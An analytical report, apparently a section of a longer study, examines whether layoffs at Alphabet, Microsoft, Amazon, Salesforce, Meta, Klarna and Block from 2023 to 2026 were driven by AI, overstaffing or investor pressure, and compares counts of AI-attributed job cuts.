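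In a second letter, dated the day of the announcement, Hohn asked for a larger cut of about 20%, to around 150,000 people, as Taylor (2023) reports in *Rishi Sunak's old hedge fund boss*. He also wanted Alphabet to "limit stock-based compensation given the depressed share price", a reference to the dilution that a lower share price creates. Alphabet still had about 182,500 employees at the end of 2023, so it met only a small part of his demand. At the median Alphabet pay of nearly $300,000, the 12,000 jobs would have cost about $3.6 billion a year, or 6% of the company's profit, so it could easily have kept paying these people.

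Microsoft justified its layoffs by the need to control costs, but also by the opportunity in AI. In *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, Nadella (2023) said that customers were trying to do more with less and that costs had to match revenue. He also described AI as the next major wave of computing and said the company would keep hiring in strategic areas. Five days later, Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. In its regulatory filing, however, Microsoft attributed the layoffs to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities", according to DW (2023). Nadella did not say that the layoffs would fund the AI investment, though an outsider could fairly conclude that Microsoft was moving money from payroll to AI.

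In January 2023, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the first 18,000 job cuts to an uncertain economy and several years of rapid hiring. These cuts equaled 6% of the company's roughly 300,000 corporate employees, according to *Amazon CEO says job cuts to exceed 18,000 roles* (Dastin and Kumar, 2023). When Jassy announced about 9,000 more in March, he said the aim was to be leaner while still investing in long-term projects. He did not mention AI in either announcement. Many of the cuts in both rounds fell on the human resources division, which also suggests that Amazon expected to hire less. Amazon's loss for 2022 came largely from a fall in the value of its stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker.

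Salesforce is the clearest case of a company cutting staff to raise its profit margin. Its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the American securities regulator, gives the purpose of the layoff plan as lower operating costs and better margins. In September 2022, the company had promised investors an adjusted operating margin of 25% in its 2026 financial year, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2023, two months after the layoff, it forecast 27% for its 2024 financial year.

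Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wrote that "we hired too many people". But while its staff grew by 60% over three years, partly through acquisitions, its revenue grew by about 83% over roughly the same period. Salesforce had too many people for the growth it now expected, about 10% a year, not for its existing business. In September 2023 Benioff said the company would hire about 3,300 people, which suggests that the cut went too deep in places or removed the wrong skills.

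Salesforce's results also show how accounting favours layoffs. The company recorded an $828 million restructuring charge in the quarter to January 2023, which lowered its official operating margin by 9.9 percentage points (Salesforce, 2023). In the same quarter, the restructuring raised its adjusted margin, which excludes the charge, by 1.4 points. Investors following the adjusted figure would have seen the benefit of the layoffs almost at once and none of the cost. Salesforce also spent $4.0 billion on its own shares that year, more than the $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion it expected the whole restructuring to cost.

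### Meta's share price and where the money went

Meta's share price is a clear example of investors rewarding a company for cutting staff and costs. The shares ended 2021 at $336. On 27 October 2022, after Meta reported weak results and forecast high spending, they fell by a quarter in a day to $98. They rose about 5% on the day of the first layoff, to $101, and about 7% on the day of the second, to $194. By the end of 2023 they had reached $354.

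The biggest jump came after Meta reported its 2022 results on 1 February 2023 and called 2023 its "Year of Efficiency". The shares rose 20.2% after the announcement, according to Hargreaves Lansdown, and ended the next day 23% higher. In the same announcement, Meta (2023) lowered its forecast for 2023 expenses from $94–100 billion to $89–95 billion, reduced planned capital expenditure and added $40 billion to its share buyback budget. Sales had also held up better than investors feared, so it is impossible to tell from the share price how much of the rise was due to the layoffs.

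Meta (2024) reported that revenue rose 16% in 2023 to $134.9 billion and net profit rose 69% to $39.1 billion, while headcount fell 22% to 67,317. Revenue per employee, using year-end headcount, rose from about $1.3 million to $2.0 million. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the 2022 headcount still included most of the first 11,000 people laid off. Most of the increase came from a recovery in advertising and the removal of staff Meta had hired too quickly. AI also helped, but mainly by recommending posts and targeting adverts, not by doing the work of the people who left. If a company reported a similar increase in 2026, many people would credit AI agents.

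Overstaffing is a credible explanation for Meta's layoffs. Even after them, Meta had about 50% more employees than at the end of 2019. It was closer to the company in the earlier investment example whose savings continue than to the one that later pays for lost output.

It is harder to argue that Meta laid people off in 2023 to pay for AI, because its capital expenditure fell that year from $32.0 billion to $28.1 billion. In late 2022 it had written off $1.34 billion of data-centre assets, more than the $975 million it set aside for severance and related costs in the same quarter. It did so partly to move to a design better suited to AI, however. Research and development spending rose by $3.1 billion in 2023, but only some of that was for AI. Free cash flow more than doubled to $43.0 billion, above Gerstner's target, and most of the extra money in that first year went to shareholders or into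 reserves. Meta spent $20.0 billion buying back its own shares, added almost $25 billion to its cash and securities, and announced its first dividend.

These events fit poorly with Stein's model, in which managers under pressure cut visible investments last. Meta cut its data-centre plans publicly and increased its research budget. Investors had openly asked for most of the cuts, so Meta had no need to hide them.

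### Early cases that named AI

A few companies linked AI to staffing changes in 2023 and 2024. IBM and Duolingo said that software would do work that people had done. Dropbox and Intuit wanted to replace some of their staff with people who had different skills, which may leave a company with as many employees as before.

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for jobs that AI could soon do. About 26,000 IBM employees worked in roles that did not deal with customers, such as human resources, and Krishna said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of them within five years. That would be about 7,800 jobs, or 3% of IBM's workforce. Part of the reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

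This was a forecast, not a layoff. IBM had announced 3,900 job cuts in January 2023, but linked them to businesses it had sold or spun off. Under real options theory, a hiring pause is also the right choice for a company that expects much from AI but is not sure of it.

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, ended its work with about 10% of its contractors at the end of 2023. A spokesperson said it needed fewer people for some writing and translation work, and partly credited AI. Of the early cases, this is the closest to a working AI system replacing people. Duolingo's revenue grew 44% in 2023 and it laid off none of its own employees, so a fast-growing company can evidently use AI to cut one kind of labour while it expands elsewhere. Contractors are also the easiest people to cut, because a company can usually let their contracts end without paying severance. Duolingo published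 no figures that would let outsiders check how much of the reduction was due to AI.

Dropbox, an online storage company, laid off 500 people, 16% of its staff, in April 2023. Its chief executive, Drew Houston, cited slowing growth and the arrival of AI. Dropbox had earned a profit of $553 million in 2022 on revenue of $2.3 billion. Houston said the company had moved people between teams where it could, but that its next products needed a different mix of skills, particularly in AI. He did not say that AI could do the work of the 500 people laid off. Dropbox feared missing a new market and decided that hiring specialists would be faster than retraining its existing staff.

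In July 2024, Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, laid off 1,800 people, about 10% of its workforce. It said it would hire about the same number, mainly in engineering, product development and jobs that deal with customers. It was also increasing its spending on AI. Sasan Goodarzi, the chief executive, told employees that the company does not lay people off to cut costs. Revenue for the year rose 13% to $16.3 billion, so the company had no obvious financial emergency.

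Intuit also said that 1,050 of the 1,800 employees it laid off were not meeting its performance expectations. So for more than half of the layoffs, the company's stated reason was performance rather than replacement by AI or a lack of AI skills.

If the new hires cost as much as the people they replaced, Intuit saved nothing on payroll. It expected to spend $250 million to $260 million on the layoff, or about $140,000 for each person who left. This could be called a long-term investment, since the company paid now for skills it expected to need later. The same sum would have bought a great deal of retraining, but it isn't clear whether that would have worked. A tax-software company may not be able to turn a recruiter or a support manager into a machine-learning engineer in a reasonable time, however much it spends.

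### When AI became part of the justification

The role of AI in companies' explanations changed gradually. In January 2023 Pichai blamed Google's job cuts on past hiring and mentioned AI as a reason for optimism. In January 2024 he warned staff of further cuts, saying that "to create the capacity for this investment, we have to make tough choices". AI was among the main priorities for that investment. Pichai was now giving future spending as a reason to cut jobs, though he still did not say that AI could do them. Alphabet's finances were under much less strain than a year earlier, and its shares had risen 56% over the previous 12 months.

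Companies did cite AI as a reason for layoffs in this period, but mostly from 2024, and mostly because they wanted to pay for it or hire people to work on it. They rarely claimed that AI had replaced workers, and those claims involved small numbers of people. Only later did people attribute the mass layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023 to replacement by AI. Executives did not give that reason at the time, the tools were not ready, and the cuts fell heavily on recruiters and human resources staff.

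Later counts of AI layoffs are mostly consistent with this distinction. The total of AI-attributed job cuts cited by The Irish Times (2026) begins in May 2023, after all five large companies had announced their cuts. *AI Layoffs Tracker*, by Layoffs.fyi creator Roger Lee, lists layoffs from 2024 onward. But it combines layoffs that replace people with AI, layoffs that free money for AI and layoffs at companies that AI has damaged, and it includes layoffs that either the company or the press attributed to AI. Treating every entry as a case of replacement would therefore misrepresent the 2024 layoffs too.

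The companies' own explanations also deserve some suspicion. "We hired too many people" was convenient in early 2023, when their rivals were saying the same, and it let executives take responsibility without admitting that shareholders had pressed them. Salesforce's margin targets and Meta's payments to shareholders suggest that investor pressure mattered more than the apologies implied. It is much less likely that these companies were secretly replacing people with AI. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all wanted to convince investors that they led in AI, so they would have had a strong reason to publicize a system that could do the jobs of thousands of employees.

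## Layoffs of 2025 and 2026 that companies linked to AI

By 2025, large technology companies were using AI productivity tools every day, and their executives increasingly mentioned AI when explaining layoffs. The companies that made the best-known cuts were growing and profitable. The results below are for calendar 2025, except Microsoft's, for the year to June 2025, and Salesforce's, for the year to January 2025. Gross profit, which Block uses to measure its growth, is revenue minus direct costs.

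| Company | Jobs cut | Growth | Profit, $ billion | AI in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May and July 2025 | about 15,000 | Revenue +15% | 101.8 (net) | Background only |
| Salesforce, 2025 | about 4,000 | Revenue +9% | 6.2 (net) | AI agents do the work |
| Amazon, Oct 2025 and Jan 2026 | about 30,000 | Revenue +12% | 77.7 (net) | Background, then absent |
| Block, Feb 2026 | over 4,000 | Gross profit +17% | 1.7 (operating) | Smaller teams can do more |
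| Meta, May 2026 | about 8,000 | Revenue +22% | 60.5 (net) | Savings offset AI spending |

None of these companies had to cut staff to survive. If cost pressure explains the layoffs, it must have come from shareholders, as at Meta and Alphabet in 2022, or from the cost of AI.

### Customer support at Salesforce and Klarna

Executives' clearest claims that AI had replaced workers were about customer support. Salesforce's Marc Benioff said in 2025 that AI had helped reduce the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads", according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026).

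The AI system was Agentforce, which Salesforce also sells to other companies. It had been answering questions on Salesforce's help site since October 2024. Early in 2025, the company said Agentforce had resolved 84% of 380,000 conversations and passed 2% to a person. When Benioff spoke about the 4,000 jobs, he said AI was handling about half of support conversations.

Those figures make the claim plausible, but a 44% cut still looks large. AI agents usually take the simpler questions, so the half left to staff should need more than half of the original labour. Either Salesforce had more support staff than it needed, service got slower, or AI also helped the remaining staff work faster. Salesforce published too little to tell which.

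The 4,000 figure is also a drop in headcount, not a count of layoffs. Salesforce said it had stopped replacing support staff who left and had moved hundreds of employees to sales, professional services and similar work. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Salesforce executives had lost some confidence in large language models and were relying more on fixed rules in Agentforce. That change to the product is much weaker evidence against Benioff's claim than mass rehiring would be. Of the five meanings of an AI-attributed layoff, "AI already does the work" fits Salesforce best.

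Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit, or about $57,000 for each of the 700. Most of the agents worked for outside suppliers, so much of the saving came from smaller contracts rather than Klarna's own payroll.

Klarna's own workforce shrank too, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because it stopped replacing people who left. Cost pressure explains this at least as well as AI does. Investors valued Klarna at $45.6 billion in 2021 and at $6.7 billion in July 2022, when it was losing a lot of money. In 2024 its revenue grew by 24% and it made a small profit.

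In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight when it reorganised customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna started recruiting customer service staff again, on flexible remote contracts. Siemiatkowski's correction concerned harder conversations, where customers wanted a person. Klarna's AI assistant kept handling routine questions, although some coverage treated the change as the end of the company's AI experiment. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

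Ikea also used a chatbot, which handled 47% of customers' questions to its call centres, but from 2021 the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior-design advisers. According to *Ikea's AI bot didn't replace workers. It made them more valuable* (Brady, 2026), this made the staff more valuable. Ikea had a second service that customers wanted and its support workers could learn. Salesforce found such work for only hundreds of people, and Klarna had little reason to retrain its suppliers' employees.

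Salesforce and Klarna both benefited from linking their staff reductions to AI. Salesforce wanted customers to buy Agentforce, and Klarna was preparing for its September 2025 initial public offering. Their figures may still be accurate, but neither company had much reason to mention other causes.

### Management layers at Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft announced about 6,000 job cuts in May 2025 and about 9,000 in July. It said it wanted fewer layers of management and a structure suited to a changing market, and did not claim that AI had replaced anyone. Outsiders suspected AI partly because Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said in April that software was writing 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. In May, software engineers made up more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 people Microsoft laid off in its home state of Washington.

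A tool that writes 30% of the code saves much less than 30% of a programmer's time, because programmers also decide what to build, test the code and review each other's work. If writing code takes a third of the week, the tool saves at most a tenth of the week. The evidence of replacement was stronger in Microsoft's call centres. Judson Althoff, a senior executive, reportedly told employees in July 2025 that AI had saved more than $500 million there in the previous year.

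But Nadella told staff in late July that Microsoft's total headcount was relatively unchanged, because the company had hired about as many people as it had let go. If AI had made 15,000 people unnecessary, the total would probably have fallen. It seems more likely that Microsoft was moving its payroll towards AI and other priorities, and that replacing workers directly with AI was a minor factor.

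Amazon's explanation for its layoffs changed within days. On 28 October 2025, Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a letter. CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* quotes her calling AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet". Two days later, Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and that AI was not yet behind them. "Really, it's culture," he said, according to GeekWire. Amazon's corporate headcount had tripled between 2017 and 2022, and Jassy argued that the extra layers of management slowed decisions and left the people doing the work with too little control.

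In January 2026, Galetti announced another 16,000 cuts, again blaming layers and bureaucracy, and did not mention AI (Amazon, 2026). *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff, One of the Largest Job Cuts* (Shibu, 2025) puts Amazon's corporate workforce at 350,000 in October, so the two rounds together came to about 9% of it. Galetti said Amazon did not plan regular rounds of broad cuts. The next round, in December 2026, was much smaller, at fewer than 1,000 people according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon again denied that AI was the cause, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026).

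Neither of Galetti's messages named an AI system that had taken over the departing employees' work. In his June 2025 memo, Jassy expected Amazon to need fewer people in some jobs and more in others, but wrote that it was hard to know "exactly where this nets out over time", according to GeekWire. Jassy's account of the layoffs is believable, since a company that tripled its office staff in five years may well have too many managers. But it is harder to believe that money had nothing to do with them, given what Amazon was spending on data centres.

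### Block's bet on smaller teams

Block, which owns the Square payment system and the Cash App money-transfer service, went much further. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather act early than be forced to.

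Block had real tools to support this claim, including Goose, an AI agent it built itself. It also had other reasons to cut staff. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes a restructuring that had been under way since 2024 while the share price lagged. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce was already at risk in performance reviews in early February, before Dorsey's letter.

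Dorsey had also admitted to overhiring. In late 2023, when Block had 13,000 employees, he wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert that draws on Business Insider. Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025.

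Most workplace experiments found that AI raised productivity by 15% to 30%. With gains of that size, Block could have cut roughly 1,300 to 2,300 of its approximately 10,000 jobs and still produced the same amount. To do so after its February cut to about 6,000 people, it would need a gain of about 67%. Block's engineers may have achieved that, since many of the experiments tested older tools. Otherwise, the remaining 1,700 to 2,700 cuts must reflect earlier overstaffing, work that Block decided to drop, or gains that it expected later.

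Some of the gains were certainly still to come. Dorsey said Block would now build, among other things, an AI model "to fully orchestrate the company's operations". In December 2026, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), he attributed the layoffs to a chain of command that slowed down information. The two explanations are compatible if software is to pass on the information that managers used to, but in February that software was still a plan. In its regulatory filing, Block also warned that the "expected benefits" of AI tools might not be realized, although companies routinely include such warnings.

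Block's profits have risen since the cut. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier, and adjusted operating profit rose 92% to $923 million. Dorsey said in August that Block was developing and shipping products faster than before the cut (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that product development spending fell 11% over the same period as the profit increases and concludes that AI is filling the gap left by departed staff.

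24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in Block's profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. A lender can grow quickly for a while by making more loans with its existing systems. But the payroll savings also matter. Block expects them to reach $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. The quarterly savings equal nearly half of the $443 million rise in adjusted operating profit, which would still have risen by almost 50% without them.

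Block's layoff paid for itself quickly. The company had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges by September, equal to about seven months of the expected savings. Any harm to the business would take longer to appear. In the earlier investment example, the layoff looked good for two years before lost output cancelled the savings, and only a few quarters have passed since Block's layoff.

In November 2026, Block began another round of cuts, of undisclosed size, in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Baller Alert quotes an internal notice that referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks". In February, Dorsey had argued for one large cut because he said repeated rounds damage morale and trust. The new round could mean that the tools kept improving, or that Block still wanted lower costs. Either way, it is evidence that Block did not regret the first round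 or need its old support staff back.

Block's layoffs therefore combine three of the five meanings. AI was doing some of the work in February, Dorsey expected it to do more, and the company had already been trying to shrink for two years. Dorsey's expectation is probably the most important of the three, because it explains why Block cut so many people at once instead of continuing with rounds of about 1,000.

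### Can payroll savings pay for data centres?

Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, thinks "AI's not replacing jobs, but job cuts are funding AI expenditures" (Brady, 2026). Meta has come closest to saying this, since it wanted its 2026 layoffs to partly offset its spending on AI infrastructure, according to Tech Brew.

To see whether the savings are large enough to matter, we can assume each job cost its company $300,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits. This is a high figure, since Block expects to save a little over $200,000 per job. Oracle's row uses a January 2026 estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that the company might cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs.

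| Company | Jobs | Payroll saving, $ billion a year | Capital expenditure, $ billion a year | Saving as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30,000 | 9.0 | about 200 (2026 plan) | 4.5% |
| Microsoft | 15,000 | 4.5 | 88 (year to June 2025) | 5% |
| Meta | 8,000 | 2.4 | 115–135 (2026 plan, as of January) | 2% |
| Oracle | 20,000–30,000 | 6.0–9.0 | about 50 (year to May 2026) | 12–18% |

At the three largest companies, savings from the layoffs pay for only a small part of the investment in AI. At Meta, a 2% overrun on the data-centre budget would cancel the savings. The 5% figure for Microsoft is too high, because the company was hiring other people at the same time.

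Amazon's free cash flow, a figure investors follow closely, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025 as spending on data centres and equipment rose. A payroll saving of $9 billion before tax is substantial compared with $11.2 billion.

The savings also matter for reported profit. Amazon expected to spend more than $120 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Shibu. If it had spent $120 billion entirely on servers that last six years, depreciation would reduce profit by $20 billion a year, and a payroll saving of $9 billion would offset almost half of that. Buildings last longer than servers, so the real charge would be lower and the saving would offset more of it. But another $200 billion of spending in 2026 adds a second charge, while the saving stays at $9 billion. A company that wanted to protect its profit margin this way would have to keep cutting payroll.

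Oracle had much less choice. In the year to May 2025, it spent more on capital projects than its business generated in cash. It then more than doubled its spending plan for the following year, and paid for much of this with debt. TD Cowen estimated that cuts on the scale in the table would free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash a year. That is a sizeable contribution for a company that must borrow to spend more, so Oracle best fits the theory that layoffs pay for AI.

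For Amazon and Meta, a weaker version of the theory seems right. Layoffs softened the effect of data centre spending on the figures that investors watch, though they did not pay for the data centres. This resembles Stein's prediction that managers under pressure protect visible assets and save on people and training. Amazon's capital expenditure rose by more than half in 2025 while it prepared its largest corporate layoff.

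### What AI could do at the time of the cuts

Claims that AI had replaced staff should be judged by what AI could do at the time of the layoffs. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

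The difference matters more than the percentages suggest, because somebody has to check the AI's work. Suppose that checking takes a tenth as long as doing the project, and that a person must redo every failed project from the beginning. If c is the checking time as a share of the project time and s is the success rate, then:

labour needed, compared with no AI = c + (1 − s)

At a success rate of 2.5%, the company needs 0.1 + 0.975 = 1.075 times as much labour as before, so using AI wastes time. At 41.3%, it needs 0.1 + 0.587 = 0.687 times as much, or about 31% less. AI saves labour once the success rate passes 10%. An executive who said in October 2025 that AI could take over whole projects of this kind was almost certainly wrong. By December 2026, an executive could be right to say that AI can greatly reduce the staff they need.

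A company also has to use one of the best systems. Anthropic's comparison gives Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21% each, which would save only 11% of the labour in this example. And the index leaves out much of what people do in companies, such as dealing with clients and coordinating with colleagues.

The low score in 2025 does not refute the claims by Salesforce or Klarna, because a support agent answers short, repetitive questions and the company can count how many it resolves. The score does make it unlikely that AI had taken over the varied jobs of 14,000 Amazon office workers by October 2025, which is consistent with what Jassy said. Block's case falls between these. Its engineers could use AI for parts of their work without handing over whole projects, but a 67% gain across the entire company would have been exceptional in February 2026.

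Executives who say AI has reduced the staff they need have evidence beyond capability scores. Cheaper customer support brings in few new customers, so Salesforce had little use for twice the support capacity. Keeping 4,000 extra support workers would have been a poor investment even in the long term. The company moved some of them to jobs with more potential for growth and let others leave without replacing them.

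Block argues that managers should plan for the tools they will have next year. A hiring decision commits a company for several years, while AI is improving every month. Dorsey said AI capabilities were "compounding faster every week", and the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months supports his claim. A company that waits until AI can do every task will pay people for work it no longer needs and may lose customers to leaner rivals. So far, Block's growth is consistent with his view.

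This argument is weak because it justifies almost any cut. As at Coinbase, more productive engineers are an equally good reason to keep everyone and build more. Dorsey said Block's business was strong and wanted it to release products faster, so he needed a further reason to think that 6,000 people with AI would do better than 10,000 with the same AI. The reason he gave was that large teams are slow, but that is a claim about management, and whether it is true doesn't depend on AI.

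### How executives changed their message

In August 2026, Axios found that executives had become more careful about linking AI to job cuts. Etsy, an online marketplace, cut 220 jobs that month, and its chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said the cuts "weren't driven by AI", though AI was changing the skills the company needed. Jack Conte, who runs the membership platform Patreon, said the company's 20% job cut did not come from a belief that AI could replace people. When Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs in July, its head of human resources, Amy Coleman, said AI was not replacing those jobs.

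Public opinion is a more likely explanation for this change in tone than disappointment with AI. These denials came when AI could do far more than in 2025 and had become the reason US employers most often gave for announced job cuts. Axios cites an August poll by CBS News and YouGov in which 61% of American adults expected AI to reduce economic opportunities for most people. Communications advisers told Axios that leaders should not celebrate layoffs as a success for AI, because doing so makes the company look callous and puts off recruits.

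Investors still want proof that AI spending is paying off, so executives have to satisfy shareholders as well as employees. New wording such as "AI is changing how we work" suggests efficiency to shareholders without telling employees that software has taken their colleagues' jobs. Etsy's spokesperson told Axios that the company chose its wording deliberately, to acknowledge both that it was not replacing people and that it needed different skills.

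Executives may also have mentioned AI earlier to influence the staff who stayed. Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*, suggests that linking layoffs to AI motivates the remaining employees to adopt it. If so, some of the claims made in 2025 were partly aimed at these employees, and exaggerating what AI had done would have encouraged them to use it.

The heads of AI companies softened their forecasts at about the same time. Sam Altman said in May 2026 that OpenAI had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned a year earlier that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but now pointed out that companies could use it to grow instead of cutting staff. Both sell AI to companies whose employees are worried about it, so they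 have a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

Companies' denials in 2026 that AI was replacing jobs therefore deserve as much scrutiny as their claims in 2025 that it was. A company can truthfully say "AI is not replacing these jobs" even if it cut staff to pay for data centres or expects AI to do the work next year. Coleman's statement would be easier to assess if Microsoft also reported how many of the 4,800 jobs it later refilled, and where.

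## Counts of job cuts attributed to AI

The usual source for a national count of layoffs attributed to AI is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gives. The reasons include economic conditions, restructuring, store or department closings and, since 2023, AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count does not independently measure what drove each cut.

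| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | 16,989 | over 1.4 million | about 1% |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| – January to July | 112,713 | 477,033 | 23.6% |
| – August to October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6.2% |
| – November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

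The first row comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), which gives 71,683 AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to November 2025, 54,694 of them in 2025. The full-year figure for 2025 was 54,836, so December added 142. Adding the 2026 cuts brings the total to 214,218, which matches the figure in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on the November data.

### Why the AI share rose so fast

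AI-attributed cuts rose 160% between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, but their share of all cuts more than quadrupled. The share grew faster because the total fell by 41%, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2025, employers attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 23,794 government cuts in 2026, down 92%. Outside government, announced cuts fell by roughly 23%, and the AI share still rose from about 6% to 21%.

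Some of the increase in job cuts attributed to AI may reflect a change in the reasons employers give. These cuts rose by about 88,000, while total cuts rose by only about 51,000 in technology, financial technology, insurance and consumer products combined, and fell in most other industries. At least some AI-attributed cuts must therefore have replaced cuts that employers would have attributed to something else a year earlier. Other causes may have faded as AI became more capable, or employers may have made the same sort of cuts and given a more fashionable reason, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

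The monthly pattern is another reason for caution. Employers attributed about 16,000 cuts a month to AI from January to July, and *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reports that AI was the leading reason in March, April and May. The average fell to about 2,900 a month from August to October, then the count rose to 20,992 in November. These swings probably owe less to changes in what AI could do than to two other factors. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and in August Axios found executives becoming more careful about linking AI to job cuts.

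November's increase came largely from outside the technology industry. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts that month, so even if all of them were attributed to AI, two-thirds of the AI total would have come from other industries. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly figure since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest on record. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that these employers tie AI and automation to "long-term plans for how the work gets done".

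The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In Ohio, where it is based, announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, so this plan probably accounts for most of the consumer-products figure and may account for much of the AI figure. Challenger counts plans when companies announce them, so one month's count can include several years of departures. Some of those jobs may end through retirement, and others may never be cut. Factory or warehouse automation may also have little in common with the coding assistants and support agents that most people picture when they read about AI layoffs.

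### How the definition changes the total

Lee's AI tracker on Layoffs.fyi counts tech layoffs that either the company or the press attributes to AI. Challenger's count covers every industry but includes only cuts that the employer attributes to AI. The tracker would therefore leave out Procter & Gamble but could include a tech company that never blamed AI. Because the counts only partly overlap, adding them together could count some layoffs twice, and a gap between them does not imply an error.

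The best-known layoffs of 2025 and 2026 show how much the count depends on the definition of a job cut attributed to AI. Each row in this illustration uses a looser definition than the one before.

| What counts as an AI layoff | Cases added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Salesforce, about 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Or the company expects small teams with AI to do it | Block, about 4,000 | 8,000 |
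| Or the savings help to pay for AI | Meta, about 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Or outsiders link the cut to AI | Microsoft and Amazon, about 45,000 | 61,000 |

The loosest definition gives a total 15 times as large as the strictest, for the same five companies. The strictest total could arguably be even lower, since not all of Salesforce's 4,000 job cuts were layoffs.

*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), which a commercial education site keeps up to date, put the number of people affected in 2026 at more than 170,000 by early October. Challenger's figure at the end of October was lower, at about 121,000. Duarte draws on company disclosures, earnings calls and press reports, and some of the difference could be jobs outside the United States.

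At the other extreme, Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* concludes that 79% of the AI layoffs it analysed were unrelated to AI. It also attributes less than 1% of the layoffs announced in the first half of 2025 to productivity gains from AI. The article gives no sample size or rule for deciding which layoffs count as related to AI, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

Gartner thinks the 79% it called "unrelated to AI" came from companies cutting some areas and moving staff and budgets into new roles and markets so that they could sell AI products and services. Lee's definition counts a layoff that frees money for AI as an AI layoff, so Layoffs.fyi could count the same cut as AI-related without disagreeing with Gartner about the facts. The 79% is most useful as a judgement that AI had rarely made the departing workers unnecessary. It is probably out of date, because the analysis appears to concern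 layoffs in 2025, when AI agents could do much less.

### New York's question on layoff notices

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) rules require employers to file a form at least 90 days before a mass layoff or plant closure. The form includes an automation checkbox, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology.

No employer is known to have ticked the AI box on New York's WARN layoff notices. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* counted more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, in about the first year the box was in use. In December 2026, Giella still reported no notice that cited AI. Morgan Stanley left the box empty, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), although it has discussed adopting AI tools.

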